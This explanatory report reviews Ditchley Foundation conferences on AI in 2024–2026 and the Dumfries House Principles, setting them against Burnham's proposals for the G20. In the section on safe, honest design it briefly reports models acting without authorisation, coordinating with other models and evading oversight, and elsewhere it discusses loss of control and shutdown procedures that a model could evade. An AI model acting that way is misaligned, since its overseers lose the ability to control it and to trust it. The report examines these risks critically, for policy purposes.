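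Both ideas depend on the United States remaining a willing partner. Ten weeks later, on 30–31 January 2025, guests at a conference on British growth were less sure that it would. The 35 people listed were mostly British economists, investors, officials, journalists and business leaders, among them Nigel Toon, co-founder of the AI chip company Graphcore. AI was one of many topics. According to the full summary, the Ditchley Foundation's *Great British Growth* (2025), some feared that Britain would become a "tech colony" of the United States. Participants debated whether to build on American technology or create British champions. They mentioned Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind when discussing how hard it was to finance growing companies in Britain. Some thought Britain could do well as the second or third player in a field if it was cheaper or better, and cited the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.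 Participants broadly agreed to decide sector by sector where closer integration was worthwhile, which leaves the question open for AI.

Senior security and technology figures, mainly from the United States and Europe, met for the conference on AI and national security from 27 February to 1 March 2025. Again, the Ditchley Foundation has published only a short summary of the discussion, *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025). Participants agreed almost unanimously that AI would be transformative, and found that it was developing faster than they had expected. Governments understood this intellectually but had not acted on it, and the gap between their words and their actions was growing. The threats discussed included biological and chemical weapons. The summary does not mention loss of control, but it is too short for the omission to mean much.

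The Ditchley Foundation had asked in its terms of reference whether AGI should become a national or international project, whether AI could have its own version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with inspectors, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons would survive a war in which such weapons beat those under human control. Arms control would be difficult because private companies lead the field and open-source models spread widely.

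The published conclusion makes a more modest recommendation, that leaders take part in realistic crisis exercises so that they experience the scale of the coming change. Governments can do this cheaply and without a treaty. It might also help address the complaint that officials understood the problem but did nothing, since people often take a danger more seriously once they have had to make decisions about it. But exercises prepare leaders to respond to a crisis and do little to prevent one.

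### News and disinformation

Ditchley held a conference on AI and the news on 5–6 December 2024 with the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy. The 34 people listed included the chief executives of CNN and Channel 4, executives from Google and Meta, and editors from India, South Africa and Colombia.

About half the world's population went to the polls in 2024, and many people had expected AI fakes to disrupt the elections. *The Role of the Fourth Estate in Democracies* (2024), a full summary from the Ditchley Foundation, records that participants disagreed about whether disinformation had made a significant difference. Some saw no real evidence that it had, while others argued that much of it might have gone unnoticed. Romania had just annulled the first round of its presidential election over a suspected foreign influence operation on TikTok. The annulment supports the worry about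 foreign manipulation, but the summary does not say that the operation used AI.

A working group on AI and media regulation agreed that newsrooms had to experiment with AI or fall behind. One participant estimated that 40% of newsroom staff had never touched an AI tool. Everyone wanted newsrooms to be open about using AI, but they disagreed on whether that meant labelling only whole articles written by AI or something broader. Publishers had to choose between selling their content to AI companies, as the Associated Press had done, and suing them, as the New York Times had. Small publishers might not have this choice, because an AI company would probably need only one or two good news sources in each country.

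By the workshop of 25–26 September 2025, the danger to publishers was more immediate. The Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI, tech platforms and regulation on the media landscape* (2025), a short summary without a guest list, calls AI "a wrecking ball" for many of them. Google's AI summaries answered readers' questions directly, so fewer people visited the news sites that had paid for the reporting. Some participants thought AI answers would become more authoritative by drawing on many sources. The workshop also discussed protecting publishers' material from AI companies that copy it without paying. The best argument for such protection is that AI answers could become more authoritative only if somebody still paid for the reporting.

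A larger media conference on 4–6 December 2025 covered independent journalism, media literacy and possible regulation. The Ditchley Foundation's short summary, *The Role of the New Fourth Estate in Renewing Democracy* (2025), contains no specific conclusion about AI. *Ditchley's 2025 media conference features in Columbia Journalism Review article* (2026), also from the foundation, quotes an account by Emily Bell of Columbia University, who attended. She wrote that the central question was whether journalists and technology platforms are really allies, or have aims so opposed that an alliance would be dangerous.

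The Ditchley Foundation's *News vs Noise* (2026), the advance outline for a workshop on 25–26 June 2026, raised the possibility that AI agents and personalised news would make public service broadcasting obsolete.

### Work again, in 2026

Ditchley returned to the subject of employment at a conference on 26–28 February 2026. The organisers planned to study national security, defence, science and technology, where AI was already changing the work, and apply the lessons to the wider economy. By June, the only public account was the advance outline, the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026), which contains no conclusions or guest list. The organisers wanted "no regret actions", meaning steps worth taking however AI develops. They also wanted to discuss how people and machines could work together as AI moved from narrow assistance to acting on someone's behalf, a change the 2024 conference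 had barely considered.

On 14 April, Ditchley's Science and Technology Group discussed AI's effects on economies and nation-states with Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor. One purpose of the session was to help shape Ditchley's future agenda. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* (2026), a one-paragraph notice, gives no conclusions.

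## September to December 2026: the Dumfries House summit and its ten principles

Ditchley's earlier conferences on AI had all ended in non-binding summaries. In September 2026 the foundation instead set out to help King Charles III find out whether the leading AI companies would support a common set of principles. A meeting in Scotland and eleven weeks of private talks produced a text.

### The meeting of 17 September

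The King held the meeting at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers attended, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026). Guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind. OpenAI sent its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and the British government sent its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). Anthropic also sent a representative. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), an account from The King's Foundation, mentions civil society guests but does not name them.

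The King asked his guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI, and how to build international consensus around them. He warned about both misuse and loss of control. He spoke of the "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands". He also said people wanted reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls", and asked whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". The two dangers need different remedies, because a company can keep a dangerous model away from criminals by restricting access to it, but restricting access doesn't help if the company itself can't control the model.

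Hassabis told the meeting that AGI was a few years away. The estimate is vague, but it came from the chairman of a company trying to build AGI. If he is right, there would be little time to put any principles into practice.

The companies had arrived divided. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay arguing that the industry should deliberately slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed, according to *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026). Speaking after the King, Huang instead argued that safety was up to each company: "When a product is not safe enough, we should hold it back". A slowdown would probably hurt Nvidia's sales, though that doesn't make him wrong. Gioino concluded that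 the split left no clear path to the consensus the King had called for, and the executives made no public commitments.

### Eleven weeks of confidential talks

Ditchley facilitated more confidential discussions in the autumn and published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, when the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ditchley developed the text in talks with participants. This suggests the foundation's staff drafted the principles, although Ditchley's announcement says only that they "evolved" through the discussions.

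The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement, but reports of his remarks do not explain what the disagreement was about. Confidentiality presumably helped, as it does at Ditchley's conferences, because a company can give way on a point without having to explain itself in public. But it also makes the result harder to interpret. A Director's Note at least sets out competing views, whereas readers of an agreed text can't tell whether a phrase is general because everyone believed it or because participants objected to anything more specific.

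Ditchley named six companies whose people had contributed, none of them Chinese: Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. In the same announcement, it mentioned its part in the 2023 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, which suggests that it sees the value of having both sides present.

### Did the companies sign anything?

Reports differ on the companies' role in the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the guidelines as developed "with" the companies. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, wrote that people from the six companies had agreed to the principles, but that the text lists no signatories. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer from a small news site,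 goes furthest, referring to "signatories" without identifying any signatures.

The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), does not thank anyone for signing or claim that any company has adopted the principles. It quotes George Osborne, the former British Chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, as saying "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI". Hassabis also praised the initiative.

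People from six companies took part, OpenAI welcomed the text, and Google DeepMind's chairman spoke well of it, but there is no good evidence that any company signed it. "Agreed" may fairly describe how the talks ended, but a person who accepts a draft in a private meeting does not necessarily commit their employer to it.

The principles are voluntary. They carry no penalties, and no organisation is responsible for checking whether companies follow them. The Ditchley Foundation says they offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system".

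### Prudence at the frontier

Thesis9 lists the headings of all ten principles and reports, citing Politico, that each comes with "practical implications". Four of the ten relate most directly to loss of control and the power of AI companies.

The first of these four is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Developers must also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). In practice, a prudent developer would test a new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if the results were bad, and a prudent government would have its own experts to check those results.

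Prudence is so broad a principle that hardly anyone at Dumfries House could have objected to it. Huang could accept it as a description of what Nvidia already does, while Amodei could cite it in support of a coordinated slowdown. To show that a developer had been imprudent, a critic would need to know in advance which test results should have stopped the release. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 had at least asked for red lines of that kind.

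Huang's standard may also take effect too late, because it applies to products that a company is about to release. On 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company could look very prudent by keeping a model from the public for months, while using it to build the next one. If the principle doesn't cover models used inside the company, it doesn't address the route to loss of control that worried Byrne.

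### Accountable power

Another heading is that power "carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Constantin takes this to mean power over AI, which would cover both the companies that build it and the governments that use it. A developer might have to disclose who decides to release a model and let someone outside the company challenge the decision. A government might have to do the same for AI used by its police or armed forces.

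The heading leaves out whom the powerful should answer to. A chief executive already answers to shareholders, who may prefer the riskier choice, and a minister answers to a parliament that may not understand the technology. Unless the principle specifies whom they should answer to, almost anyone can claim to satisfy it.

Some of the most powerful companies in the world helped to write a principle about accountability in confidential talks, and the public can't find out what they asked Ditchley to change. This secrecy is awkward given the subject. It doesn't make the principle insincere, but it does suggest that much remains to be done to put accountability into practice.

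### Human accountability where "stakes are ultimate"

This principle has the most specific reported content. According to Thesis9, when AI helps to make the weightiest decisions about someone's health, education, security or treatment by the justice system, that person should be able to appeal to a human being. An auditor could test this by checking whether a hospital or court has a route of appeal, and by counting how many people used it and how often they won.

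The quality of the appeal is harder to check. People were involved throughout the prosecutions of Britain's sub-postmasters, which came up at Ditchley in 2024, but they believed the faulty software. A right of appeal helps only if the person hearing it has the knowledge and authority to overturn the machine's decision.

An appeal also comes after the decision. It can reverse a university's refusal of a place, but it can't undo a missile strike or help once an AI system has escaped its operators' control. Those are surely the cases where the stakes are closest to "ultimate".

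ABC News summarised the principle differently, as requiring that humans always be in control of the technology. This is a much stronger requirement than accountability, the term used in the heading that Thesis9 gives. A company could accept full legal responsibility for a system it had no means of stopping. Victims could then sue the company, but they would be no safer. If the drafters meant control, it would have been better to use that word in the heading.

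### Safe, honest and transparent by design

The fourth principle is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Safety needs a standard, because no useful system is completely safe. A developer can test honesty by giving a model a task, recording what it does, and comparing the record with the model's own account. Transparency could range from telling users that they are talking to a machine to publishing safety test results.

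"By design" is the difficult part, because large language models are "grown rather than written", as Ditchley's guests heard in 2023. Engineers can only train a model towards honesty and then test how well the training worked. The day before the summit, OpenAI had reported six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to ABC News. The models had acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models and evaded oversight. The report was a good example of transparency by a developer, but the incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet guarantee safe or honest behaviour by design.

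Some limits on transparency also suit the companies. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The redactions may have had sound security reasons, but a company can also cite security to hide something embarrassing, so a useful transparency rule would have to settle who decides what stays secret.

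According to Thesis9, the text also states that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. A regulator could make this fairly concrete, for example by testing whether a chatbot presses a child to keep talking.

### The other six

The remaining headings are broader. The middle column below gives plausible readings of them, since each heading would allow several.

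| Principle | What it might require | What the heading leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "an essential engine of human progress" | Governments support research and adoption | Nobody can break it, because it is a belief about AI |
| AI must serve people and the environment | Developers limit the energy and water that data centres use | How much is too much, and what to do when the two aims conflict |
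| The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital | Developers apply the same standards to robots, vehicles and drones | Whether machines that can injure people need stricter standards than chatbots |
| Fair sharing of benefits and burdens | Governments tax AI profits or pay for wider access | What share is fair, and between whom |
| More opportunities for fulfilling work | Employers redesign jobs before cutting them | Whether a company that automates jobs is in breach |
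| Wider benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people | Schools and developers give poorer pupils tools as good as anyone's | How large an improvement, and by when |

The principle about the physical world is more useful than it looks, because it at least makes it difficult to argue that robots and drones are a separate subject. Ditchley's 2023 conference had barely discussed them. The education principle would be the easiest to turn into a target, because governments already measure the attainment gap between richer and poorer pupils.

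On the environment, Thesis9 reported a warning that data centres may not be sustainable "environmentally or politically" if companies build them without involving local communities. The political risk gives companies a self-interested reason to consult residents, which may persuade them more than an appeal to their values.

### Arguments for and against the text

Hassabis made the most interesting case for the principles. In remarks reported by The Straits Times, he said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to what values people want to live by, what relationship they want with technology, and how countries can work together. He has a point, because even if a law requires companies to test their models, people will still have to decide what they want to do with their lives once machines can do most of their jobs.

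Unfortunately, the principles don't settle the deepest of these questions. The Ditchley Foundation itself says they can't resolve what form AI should ultimately take, or what it would mean for humans to be "no longer the sole source of advanced intelligence". On the first question, Hassabis argued that developers should build AI as a tool for science and human progress, and should not build an unaccountable, fully autonomous or conscious entity. Many people would disagree with him, but if the principles had adopted his view, those people would have had a definite position to debate.

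His comments on safety research were also more specific than any of the ten headings. He said that the time left to get the science right was getting shorter and that the field needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", a tenfold increase against which anyone could check a company's budget.

A more practical argument for the text is that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote it. Thesis9 argued that if a company that welcomed the principles later removes any route of appeal to a human, its critics can more easily show that its conduct contradicts its words. This is probably the main way a voluntary text could have an effect, but it depends on knowing who has accepted the text. It would work fairly well against OpenAI, which publicly welcomed the principles, but a company that only sent someone to the talks could reply that it never promised anything.

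The King's involvement helped bring the companies together. James Arroyo, Ditchley's Director, said the gathering would have been impossible without him. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that an invitation to Buckingham Palace has a certain cachet, and that Britain can speak with some independence because it isn't one of the two leading AI powers. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called the principles "timely". These comments give good reason to think that the King can bring people together, but no reason to think that the companies will behave differently afterwards.

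Geo News' *King Charles faces bold AI backlash* (2026) reported that campaigners wrote "AI? Eh naw" in giant letters on the beach at Prestwick before the September meeting. The principles did not exist yet, but the campaigners would have found little in them to support, since the text calls AI essential and so excludes the view that people might do without it.

The standard objection to voluntary pledges is that AI companies have made many of them and still face few enforceable rules. The Times nicknamed the text the "Machina Carta", after the Magna Carta of 1215, which allowed 25 barons to seize the King's castles if he broke his word. The Dumfries House Principles give nobody a comparable power over AI companies. It would be worse if governments treated a voluntary text as a substitute for law, but that seems unlikely in Britain, where the Prime Minister was already pursuing his own agreement.

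### What engineers would have to do

The King said on 4 December that he hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles. Sir John Lazar, President of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave the clearest account of what that would involve. He said it must be clear who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life, from design through use to decommissioning, and that engineers must test and verify systems, keep monitoring them as they change, and be "equipped to intervene when things go wrong".

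This is more useful than the headings because an inspector could ask for evidence of each part: a named person, a test report, a monitoring log, and a working way to shut the system down. The ability to shut the system down matters most for loss of control. It is also the hardest to verify, because a procedure that works on today's models may not work on a more capable one that has learned to evade oversight.

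### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham went to the reception at Buckingham Palace, but he had already put forward four principles of his own to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body on AI risks. The institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

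His four principles, in the transcript published by Byrne, are:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
- **AI for good.** Governments and developers maximise the benefits while keeping dangerous models away from bad actors.

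The most important addition is independent verification, which does not appear in any of the ten Dumfries House headings. A company can call itself prudent, accountable and transparent on its own, but independent verification requires a real concession, because the company must give outsiders access to its models and staff.

Burnham told the committee that his plan drew on conversations with the leading laboratories, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. Some people in the laboratories had said that intervention was needed. He mentioned the work of the King and Ditchley only briefly, as something happening "as well".

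Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in January 2027. Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to endorse at their Manchester summit that November. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could cover governments that were not involved in the Dumfries House text. But it would need the support of President Trump, who in September dismissed calls for a slowdown. Burnham has also said that waiting until the November summit would be too slow, according to Politico, as cited by Thesis9.
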